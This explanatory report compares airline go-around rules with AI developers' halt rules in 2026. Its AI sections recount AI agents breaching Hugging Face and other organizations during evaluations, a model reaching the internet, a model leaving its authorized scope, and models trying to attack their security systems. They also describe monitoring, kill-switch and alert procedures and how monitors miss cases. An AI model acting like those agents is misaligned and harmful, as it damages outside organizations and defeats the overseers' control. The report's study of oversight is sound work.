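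Blajev and Curtis recommend that the pilot who isn't responsible for the go-around decision make the callout, so that both pilots take part in the decision. The callout should state a fact, which leaves less room for argument about judgment or rank. They say the other pilot should reply "continue" or "roger" rather than "landing", which makes the decision sound final while a go-around is still possible.

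If the approach is unstable at 500 feet, the pilot monitoring repeats the call every 100 feet until the pilot flying corrects the problem or the aircraft reaches a critical height. At that height, the call becomes an instruction to go around. With a final gate at 300 feet, the pilot monitoring would call "unstable" at 500 and 400 feet and "go around" at 300, about 15 seconds after the first call. Blajev and Curtis's proposed guidelines use a 50-foot interval, which would mean a call about every four seconds. They compare the repeated calls to ground proximity warnings, which continue until the danger has passed.

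The calls continue after the last gate. The pilot monitoring announces the end of the touchdown zone, the part of the runway where the aircraft should touch down, and adds "deep landing" if the aircraft is landing too far down the runway. Blajev and Curtis suggest "drifting" and "drift limit" for an aircraft moving away from the centerline. These calls are meant to prevent accidents that follow stable approaches.

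An active callout can still become a habit. According to the pilot website Code7700, "500 feet, stable" has become almost automatic, even when the approach isn't really stable. Pilots can also misjudge an approach. In the simulator test of a 300-foot gate, most pilots who landed from approaches outside the limits thought they had been stable. A call that included a reading, such as the number of knots above reference speed, would at least require the pilot to look at the instruments.

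The details of this design are based mostly on expert opinion. The Presage survey found that prompts were much more common before go-arounds than before landings, but it didn't compare active and passive procedures. A captain can also ignore even the final instruction, as the captains at Mangalore and Reading did.

### What happened at Porter

Porter set out to improve compliance in 2015 with help from Presage. It replaced the silent check with calls at 500 and 100 feet, when the pilot monitoring must say "stable" or name the deviation. Gronlund reports that the airline's overall go-around rate rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights after the change.

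For an airline with 30,000 flights a year, that increase would mean going from about 22 go-arounds to 52, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But Porter started far below the usual rate of 2.9 per 1,000 and stayed below it. The figures also include go-arounds for every reason, so they aren't compliance rates.

If 40 in every 1,000 of Porter's approaches were unstable at 500 feet, and every go-around followed one of them, compliance rose from 1.9 percent to 4.3 percent. These figures are rough upper limits, so even after more than doubling its go-arounds, the airline could have been close to the industry's compliance rate of 3 percent.

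The result could look much better at a lower height. If, for example, only five in every 1,000 approaches were still unstable at 100 feet, crews could have gone around from as many as 35 percent of them. Gronlund plots the rate of unstable approaches at 500 feet and between 200 and 100 feet. Those are the right measurements to compare, but he doesn't give the figures.

In a workshop flyer, Flight Safety Foundation quotes Gronlund as saying that Porter doubled its go-arounds from unstable approaches and reduced unnecessary ones. The claim is plausible given the overall rate, but it is a testimonial for Presage's services.

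Gronlund sees the larger number of go-arounds at around 100 feet as a sign that the procedure is working, because crews are making fewer unnecessary ones. Crews may be using the extra height to correct small problems and going around only when that fails. But they may also be deciding later, when there is less room for error. In the Foundation's review of investigated go-arounds, late decisions were more common in the high-risk cases.

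Porter also promoted a no-fault policy and monitored the results, so the callouts may not be the only cause of the improvement. According to Gronlund, an independent survey found that almost all of Porter's pilots supported the new procedure. Their support matters because pilots have to apply the rule without supervision, but it doesn't show how often they followed it.

### Automatic alerts

An automatic alert doesn't depend on a junior pilot's willingness to challenge a captain, or on either pilot noticing the deviation. Blajev and Curtis describe two systems that use different information.

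| | Honeywell SmartLanding | Airbus Runway Overrun Protection System |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Approach angle, speed and flap setting | The aircraft's energy and the runway length available |
| First alert | Spoken, from 450 ft | "Runway too short" on the display, from 400 ft |
| Later alert | "Unstable, unstable", at 300 ft | Spoken, at 200 ft |

The Honeywell system sounds an alert when the aircraft is too fast, too steep or not properly configured. The Airbus system continually compares the distance the aircraft needs to stop with the runway it has left. An aircraft 25 knots too fast on approach to a very long runway could therefore trigger only the Honeywell alert, while one that meets the usual stability criteria on approach to a short runway could trigger only the Airbus one.

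The Airbus method partly addresses pilots' complaint that the gates flag harmless deviations, because it estimates the danger of an overrun directly. But its estimate can be only as accurate as its assumption about how well the brakes will work on that runway. It also isn't designed to warn of hard landings or veering off the side of the runway.

Neither system can replace a callout at 500 feet. At the usual rate of descent, Honeywell's first alert comes about four seconds after the aircraft passes that height and its last about 15 seconds after, so a crew that waits for an alert has already broken the older rule. Pilots might also come to treat the absence of an alert as permission to continue, even though the Honeywell inputs that Blajev and Curtis list don't include an unfinished checklist or a deviation from the runway centerline.

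False alarms could make an alert less useful over time. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 approaches are unstable at 300 feet and the system detects all of them. If it also sounds on 1 percent of the other 990, about half of its alerts will be false. Pilots who keep hearing it on good approaches will learn to ignore it. Designers can reduce false alarms by allowing larger deviations, but then the system will miss more approaches that break the airline's rule.

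Blajev and Curtis think airlines should prioritize installing these systems where they can, and that alerts "could be the single most effective way to improve go-around decisions". Their view is expert opinion, based on how people make decisions and on the success of terrain and collision warnings. In November 2014, according to Flight Safety Foundation, Curtis said the new monitoring systems were early in their development but showed promise. He expected that alerts as robust as the terrain and collision warnings would soon be possible.

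Those warnings are a useful but imperfect comparison, because a crew that hears "unstable" may already know about the deviation and believe it can correct it, while a crew that hears "pull up" usually has a clear reason to obey at once. Even so, the Mangalore captain continued through repeated ground proximity warnings. An airline could test the effect of "unstable" alerts by fitting them to some of its aircraft and comparing how often crews with and without them land from approaches still unstable at 300 feet, on the same routes and in similar weather.

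### Targets and follow-up

Airlines can also change what happens after an unstable landing by adopting the targets and follow-up that Blajev and Curtis recommend. Curtis told the same 2014 conference that managers who have a target will set up ways to meet it, but "without those targets, you're going to manage something else that day".

The airline that investigated every continued unstable approach from June 2013 to May 2015 was apparently Emirates, since Flight Safety Foundation (2018) lists the same measures alongside a chart of Emirates' go-around rate over those two years. The program is an example of close oversight, but the go-around rate alone can't show whether it worked. The rate can rise because of bad weather, or fall because fewer approaches are unstable, without any change in how crews respond to unstable approaches.

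A compliance target has a similar weakness, because managers can meet it by counting only the worst approaches as unstable. It works better with a fixed definition of an unstable approach and a second target for the number of unstable approaches that end in a landing. An airline would also need to monitor go-arounds for problems, so that it didn't just reward crews for making more of them.

Follow-up also has to be fast. *Contribution of Unstabilised Approaches to Aircraft Accidents and Incidents* includes the case of an ATR turboprop that overran the runway at Jabalpur, India, on March 12, 2022. The captain, who had been in command for just over four months, continued an unstable approach. The aircraft first touched down more than halfway along the runway, bounced, and finally came down with 400 meters left.

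The captain had made six similar approaches in the previous five days. The airline was supposed to track such approaches in its flight data, but nobody had detected them. Even if its software had worked, a monthly review would have come too late.

After First Air Flight 6560 crashed in August 2011, Canada's Transportation Safety Board recommended that Transport Canada require airlines to monitor and reduce unstable approaches that continue to a landing. Transport Canada advised airlines to do this in a 2014 safety alert. The board later wrote that major airlines needed to make more use of flight data and non-punitive policies, and to check that these reduced the number of unstable landings.

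In *TSB Recommendation A14-01*, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada now rates the regulator's response as fully satisfactory and lists the file as closed. The rating covers what the regulator did, not how often Canadian crews go around.

### Telling crews the rate

Pilots may not know how rarely crews follow the rule. Blajev and Curtis suggest that briefings every two months or so include accident statistics and the 3 percent compliance figure, or the airline's own figures if it has them. They write that a few such statistics can significantly raise awareness.

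The evidence for this is weak. It comes largely from the few surveyed managers who reported low compliance at their own airline, and nobody tested the effect of giving them the figure.

Telling pilots that 97 percent of unstable approaches continue to a landing could backfire by making it seem normal to land. Feedback would probably work better if it covered specific events at the pilots' own airline and what management wanted crews to do differently. In *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (2013), Smith, Jameson and Curtis argue that a company that doesn't respond to unstable landings implicitly allows them to continue. Publishing a monthly figure without acting on it might have the same effect.

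### Briefings and practice

Naming the trigger in a briefing lets the crew agree on it before the workload rises. Blajev and Curtis want the pre-descent briefing to cover which deviations will lead to a go-around and what would make the crew abandon the landing after crossing the threshold. A second, shorter briefing just before the approach would cover changes, such as a stronger tailwind.

In Premium on Safety (2020), Curtis says pilots in the Presage survey who went around had briefed more on potential threats and "were ready for a go-around". The detailed answers are less clear. Among pilots who reported a contaminated runway, 88 percent of those assigned to recall a go-around said they had considered or discussed it, compared with 60 percent of those assigned to recall a landing. For turbulence, the figures were 75 and 49 percent.

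For wind shear, tailwinds and poor visibility, however, the pilots who landed were slightly more likely to report having considered or discussed the threat, though none of these differences was significant. The question also combined thinking about a threat with discussing it, so the answers don't show what crews said in a briefing. The survey gives some support to preparing for particular threats, but it doesn't show that briefings cause go-arounds.

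The captain at Roanoke briefed a go-around and landed anyway. A more useful briefing would set a condition either pilot could recognize, such as "if we're not down by the end of the touchdown zone, we go around", and make the other pilot's call enough to start a go-around.

Simulator practice is meant to make going around less daunting and the decision quicker. Chris Shieff (2021), writing for the aviation information service OPSGROUP, says studies show that pilots are more reluctant to go around in situations they haven't practiced, such as after a bounced landing. He doesn't identify the studies. The Presage survey is evidence against this, since pilots who landed were as confident in their ability to fly a go-around as those who went around.

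Practice could still improve safety by making go-arounds less likely to go wrong, even if it didn't make them more common. To improve compliance, an exercise would have to train the decision as well as the maneuver. An instructor could avoid telling the crew that the session is about go-arounds, give them a late runway change and a tailwind, let the approach become unstable, and see what they do. When a go-around is scheduled at 200 feet, the crew has nothing to decide.

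Crews in a simulator usually expect trouble, so their compliance there might be a poor guide to how they act on ordinary flights. An airline would need to compare its crews' flight data from before and after the training to know whether the effect lasted.

### Changing several things at once

Some programs combine new gates with callouts and training. Smith and colleagues warned in 2013 against making these changes separately, because lowering the decision height without making crews more alert could increase risk.

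Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* describes a program that grew out of the Foundation's 2017 proposals and was studied and developed from 2018 to 2020. The airline lists problems during go-arounds among the risks, along with runway excursions and low compliance, so it had reason to want better-chosen go-arounds as well as more of them. To show whether compliance rose, it would have to apply the same definition of an unstable approach to flights before and after the change.

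Aviation Week's *Checklist* reports that the Citation Jet Pilots association, whose 1,306 members operated 838 aircraft, joined Presage and the safety company Wyvern in a study of go-around decisions by pilots flying business jets alone. According to Presage Group's *Pilot Association Aims To Curb Runway Excursion Accidents*, the resulting "Safe to Land" program has three approach gates with spoken callouts and gives pilots limited room to correct an approach before they must go around.

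A pilot flying alone has no second pilot to challenge a wrong call. Speaking the call aloud may still make the pilot check the instruments, and a fixed gate makes it harder to keep postponing the decision.

Presage Group's *Navigating the Skies with Confidence* claims that members have had no accidents or incidents related to approaches and landings since the program began. Presage helped design the program, and its claim doesn't show how often pilots complied. A clean record over a short period is also weak evidence when accidents are rare. If members together averaged one such accident a year, they would have about a one-in-seven chance of having none in two years, even if the program did nothing.

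## Halt rules at AI developers and the record of their use

Some AI developers have also written down in advance when they will stop. A pre-authorized halt is a stop to training, testing, deployment or release for which the developer has decided beforehand what triggers it and who can order it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, compares the policies of 12 developers. One element it describes is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the right safeguards are in place.

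OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, both stopped work more than once in 2026. Most of these halts don't seem to have followed a trigger the company published beforehand.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

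In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

At the Critical level, the instruction in all three categories is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also controls when the halt can end.

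The self-improvement trigger could come late. A model meets one of its two tests if it speeds up research so much that, for several months, each new generation takes a fifth of the time one took in 2024 (four weeks, for example). If "several months" means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations before the model met this test. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could apply sooner but requires more judgment.

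OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI, the group may recommend approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections. The company's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. So the leaders who decide whether to halt would also have to explain a delay to customers and investors.

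The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, gave the company more choice. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other measures such as more precise testing.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause development. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the pause commitment.

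The July 8, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a collective action problem as the reason. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

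The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has made some commitments to follow the recommendations, but only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

One of the policy's thresholds covers AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A developer could attach a halt to a threshold that specific, but when this one is reached, Anthropic plans to do security research, keep fuller records of its AI development, test its models' behavior, and publish risk reports.

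Anthropic says that since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of those reports and approve the reviewers. This gives the trust some control over who checks the evidence, but not the authority to stop a training run.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did "never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The same objection applies to the conditional commitments in the policy.

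A LessWrong commenter replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic's position. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But this assumes that other companies would go just as fast whether or not Anthropic stopped. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If so, a halt at Anthropic would also slow its rivals somewhat, which weakens the case against stopping alone.

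OpenAI has since called for shared rules too. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that the company proposed on November 30 that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. One aim is to keep cautious companies from losing out commercially.

### What stopped in 2026

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. OpenAI began releasing its Astra model in September.

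| Date and developer | What stopped | What prompted it | Trigger published beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, Anthropic | Access to Claude Fable | A way around the model's safeguards | None known |
| July, OpenAI | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Breach of Hugging Face | None known |
| July–August, Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Apparently, breaches of three organizations during tests | None known |
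| August 7, OpenAI | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Tests that could not rule out Critical capability | Critical threshold |
| August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Hugging Face breach and Astra's test results | Critical threshold, in part |
| September, OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | None known for the wider halt |
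| September, OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests | Possibly the rule on safeguards before release |
| November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher internal standard for security and alignment | None known |

The companies made nearly all of these decisions themselves. The exception is Claude Fable, where the US administration set the terms for the model's return, according to thezvi's *AI #173*. OpenAI didn't say in its posts about the August halts who ordered them, so the Safety Advisory Group's part is unclear.

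In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported on August 26 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Critical threshold did not cover this case because it concerns a model's capabilities, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

That changed with Astra, when OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on August 7, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown, while Fortune (2026) described it as a commitment to pause development at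 the threshold.

OpenAI followed its own rule if its new controls amounted to a Critical standard, because it then only had to stop the work that fell short of them, which it did. Otherwise, it should have stopped all further development of Astra. OpenAI did act before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, which is more cautious than waiting for proof.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the wider training pause on August 18. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but later wrote that it had paused some training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, giving a looser reason, that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model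 capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time.

A revision may be justified, because a capability threshold can miss the model that behaves worse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes simulated tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated only High, attempted this in 56 percent of tests run without its usual safeguards, while Astra, the first model rated Critical, never did.

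OpenAI designed these tests itself, and one good result doesn't establish how Astra behaves elsewhere. But the next version's behavior gave OpenAI a reason to stop. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of that version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 18, also covers the decision.

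### A delay that outsiders can't check

Anthropic's latest halt, which followed no incident, delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30 and said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

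A commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic's normal development cycle might have given its computers other work in those weeks anyway. Another commenter thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

There is some evidence that the delay is real. In a stock market filing on October 26, Anthropic had already told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could in principle compare the original schedule with what happened.

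Amodei also announced a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains any model that "advances the frontier". During that time, the company won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. This is closer to a pre-authorized halt than the six-week delay was, because the wait applies without anyone having to find a danger first. But Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and what research is exempt as safety work.

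### How quickly work stopped and resumed

| Halt | From first sign to halt | Duration | Terms of restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, Claude Fable | Unclear | At least 7 days | Administration wanted the weakness fixed |
| July, OpenAI research runs | 7–9 days after the attack | Varied by run | New security controls for each run |
| July–August, Anthropic | About three months after the earliest breach | Several weeks | Unclear |
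| August 7, Astra work | A few days after the first test results | Varied, with many jobs still paused on August 18 | New security requirements for each job |
| August, reinforcement learning at OpenAI | Unclear | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run | Stronger safeguards and wider monitoring |
| September, training at OpenAI | Alert within 15 minutes, time to wider halt unclear | 11 days | Models cut off from the internet |
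| September, GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Open-ended | Unclear |
| November, pretraining at Anthropic | No incident | At least six weeks | Anthropic's own security and alignment standard |

The longest delays came before anyone knew there was a problem. According to OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face, the attack took place on July 11–13, and the discovery that OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible came on July 20. OpenAI paused the affected kinds of research immediately after the incident became known. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations dating back to April, though it may not have learned of the breaches until long after they happened.

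Before the incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and evaluation in which models used tools. It later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built the new system after studying the incident, so the replay is an easier test than an unfamiliar problem would be.

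In the September 20 incident, the monitoring system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* gives October 1 as the date training resumed, which fits a halt that began on the day of the incident.

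OpenAI's August rules include the clearest pre-authorized halt of the year. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the violation is real.

OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity. If both targets are only just met, the teams would decide to pause about an hour after detection. The company estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

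In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that carries out such decisions. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Each research job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. If Control Room fails, every request for output is refused until it recovers (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*).

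OpenAI has also started to require evidence that some work is safe before it continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI posted on September 28, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, which set out the evidence that an activity is safe enough, as an aspiration. By mid-November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This could stop work that nobody has shown to be safe, but only if reviewers are willing to reject some of the safety cases.

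The August restart is less reassuring about how firmly OpenAI applies its thresholds. OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place before it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, on August 28. But it didn't announce that Astra itself had met the Critical threshold until four days after the restart.

### The missing count

The tables list only halts that became public. Calculating a compliance rate also requires knowing how often a trigger was met and work continued, which flight data show for unstable approaches. No developer is known to publish that number, so we cannot calculate a compliance rate for any of these rules.

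CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many false alerts have led to a stop. Even full disclosure would not yet give a useful rate for the Critical threshold, because OpenAI has announced only one model at that level.

The 30-minute rule is a better candidate because alerts are probably much more frequent. Suppose the monitoring system raises 200 of the highest-priority alerts in a month. The teams show within the time limit that 180 are false, and they pause the jobs that triggered 15 of the other 20. Compliance is 75 percent. An outside reviewer would also have to check a sample of the 180, since a team that wants to keep a run going could clear an alert too easily.

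Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that developers needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". If OpenAI published monthly counts of alerts, cleared alerts and pauses, outsiders could check whether it follows at least one of its halt rules. OpenAI probably has most of the records needed, because Control Room logs the jobs it ends.

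## What the go-around record implies for AI halt rules

The main lesson from go-arounds is that promising not to blame people for stopping isn't enough if they don't see the danger, or if the work continues unless somebody acts. In the Presage survey, few pilots expected a reprimand for going around, and most of those who landed thought they could manage the problem. Nobody seems to have compared go-arounds with AI halt rules in detail, so applying this lesson to AI developers is an inference.

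On September 20, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot, the monitoring system raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. But the run kept going until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

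If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for highest-priority alerts applied, the run continued about two hours too long. But the alert may have had a lower priority, because Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system rated some similar cases as less serious than OpenAI expected.

Both conditions from aviation seem to have been present, since the run continued by default and such cases could look harmless. Mediafax reports that an agent's failure to get the information it requested sometimes counted as a sign that it hadn't reached the outside, even though it had already sent requests there. Pilots make a similar mistake when they judge an unstable approach by the safe landing that followed.

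OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention fear of blame, but one incident isn't enough to show that fear is unimportant at AI developers. Nobody seems to have surveyed their staff as Presage surveyed pilots. If a survey found that employees had kept quiet about a danger to protect their careers, a no-blame promise would matter more at these companies than it seems to at airlines.

### Lessons from past disasters

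Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the most developed argument about AI from accident research in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They examine the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They find the same four problems in all three cases: commercial or schedule pressure, past success treated as proof of safety, warnings that never reached the right people, and a decline in independent oversight. They argue that AI developers now have all four.

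Barkett and colleagues' point about the burden of proof applies most directly to halt rules. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers who wanted to wait had to show that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. An AI developer repeats this mistake if it lets each stage of a release go ahead unless someone finds a failure. Barkett and colleagues would require positive evidence of safety at every stage, and would give the authority to halt to people outside the chain of managers who want to ship.

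The go-around record provides a count of ordinary decisions, which these disasters can't. It also involves a different kind of failure. Barkett and colleagues think normalization works mainly through people following their organization's rules, whereas a crew that lands from an unstable approach is breaking one. An AI developer could have either problem, or both.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they suggest looking at when developers revise their safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but follow competitive events and become more permissive if standards are slipping. The changes in 2026 give some evidence for each explanation. Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause, while OpenAI added its 30-minute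 rule after the Hugging Face breach.

Writers on software security have also taken up the idea. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger and relates it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads. Willison wonders whether anyone will care about the weakness before it causes a loss that makes headlines.

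Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares advanced AI models to airplanes and wants them to pass technical tests and audits before release, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*. This resembles how regulators certify aircraft. But airliners that land from unstable approaches have already been certified, so outside approval of a model wouldn't by itself make anyone stop when a later test goes badly.

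### The trigger and its detection

Blajev and Curtis write that for a policy to be effective, it must be clear and balance safety against getting the job done, managers must apply it consistently, and employees must be aware enough to carry it out. They found go-around policies weak in all three areas, and many AI halt rules are already weak on clarity.

Developers usually write these rules as if-then commitments, in which a model that reaches a set capability triggers a set response, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 developers on whether they commit to putting development on hold until their safeguards are sufficient. The best four scored 50 percent and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. (The study credited Anthropic with the pledge to pause that it has since dropped.)

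The wording of halt commitments can leave developers a lot of room to continue. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and Meta's commitment covered models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Under that wording, a dangerous model might not trigger a halt if a competitor's model could already enable the same threat.

A pilot who thinks 25 extra knots are harmless still knows that the speed breaks the rule, but employees applying these policies could disagree about whether the trigger had been met. A developer could test for this disagreement in advance by giving employees hypothetical test results and asking where they would stop, much as Presage did with pilots. It could also use more triggers that staff can check, such as a model reaching the internet from a closed environment. That trigger is met only after the model has got out, so the developer would still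 need capability thresholds.

AI developers may be ahead of airlines on automatic detection. According to LLMBase, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that they hadn't. It raised moderate-severity alerts for about 1,000 conversations, many of them during deliberate tests, and no alerts of the highest severity.

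That comparison can't reveal problems that both the monitor and the employees missed. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian medical services portal on June 18, and that the company didn't discover it until August 11. Monitoring for bad behavior also can't show whether a model has reached a broad capability threshold, so people still have to interpret the tests. The developer could remove some of that discretion by requiring the run to stop at a set score until someone authorizes a restart.

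### Recording decisions to continue

OpenAI requires an approved safety case for research jobs that use agents. This is the nearest equivalent in AI to an active callout, because it applies even when nothing looks wrong. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to start the job. Amodei has proposed that companies assess the risks before each new training run, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

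Both measures cover the start of the work. During a long run the evidence can change, as the weather did at Roanoke, so someone has to decide again at set points. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and could use some of these as gates. At each gate, someone who isn't responsible for the schedule would report the actual test scores and say whether they were within limits. The scores should be included because "within limits" on its own could become as automatic as "500 feet, stable". A named decision-maker would then record "continue" or "halt" and give a reason.

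Barkett and colleagues also recommend that the company document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them to people who aren't under pressure to ship. But a written answer doesn't oblige anyone to stop, just as the first officer's three calls at Mangalore didn't stop the captain. The rule therefore has to specify who can halt the run without the decision-maker's agreement.

### Making a halt easy to start and reverse

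Crews fly go-arounds so rarely that the maneuver can go wrong. Stopping a computer job is simpler, because the job can stay stopped while people work out what happened. CIOL reports that OpenAI's Control Room blocks a model's output without relying on the research job's own code, and that the surrounding process can keep running.

OpenAI has also described a lighter kind of halt, in which a monitor pauses a long session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. False alarms then cause little disruption, but the person deciding whether to restart is the one who wants the work finished, so someone else should decide when the alert is serious.

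A halt system also needs rehearsal. OpenAI expected the September run to stop automatically, and a drill might have shown that it wouldn't. For a realistic drill, the company could trigger an alert during an ordinary run without warning the team, then time each step until the output stops. It should also time the restart, because employees who have seen a run resume within an hour, with no work lost, have less reason to argue against the next pause.

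### Protection for stopping and review of continuing

Airlines promise not to punish go-arounds but often fail to ask about landings from unstable approaches. No AI developer seems to have published an equivalent promise for someone who halts a run that turns out to have been fine. Making one would take little effort, but the go-around record suggests that it would do more good if the company also reviewed every case in which a trigger was met and work continued, including those in which the run was stopped hours late.

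Such reviews are possible on a large scale. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That review looked for breaches, but a developer could search its records for ignored halt triggers in the same way.

Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault incident reports modeled on the American system for pilots. These reports could show why people continued, which a log of alerts can't. But they couldn't provide a compliance rate, because people choose what to report, as they did in Ross and Tomko's sample.

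### What a log of 200 checkpoints would show

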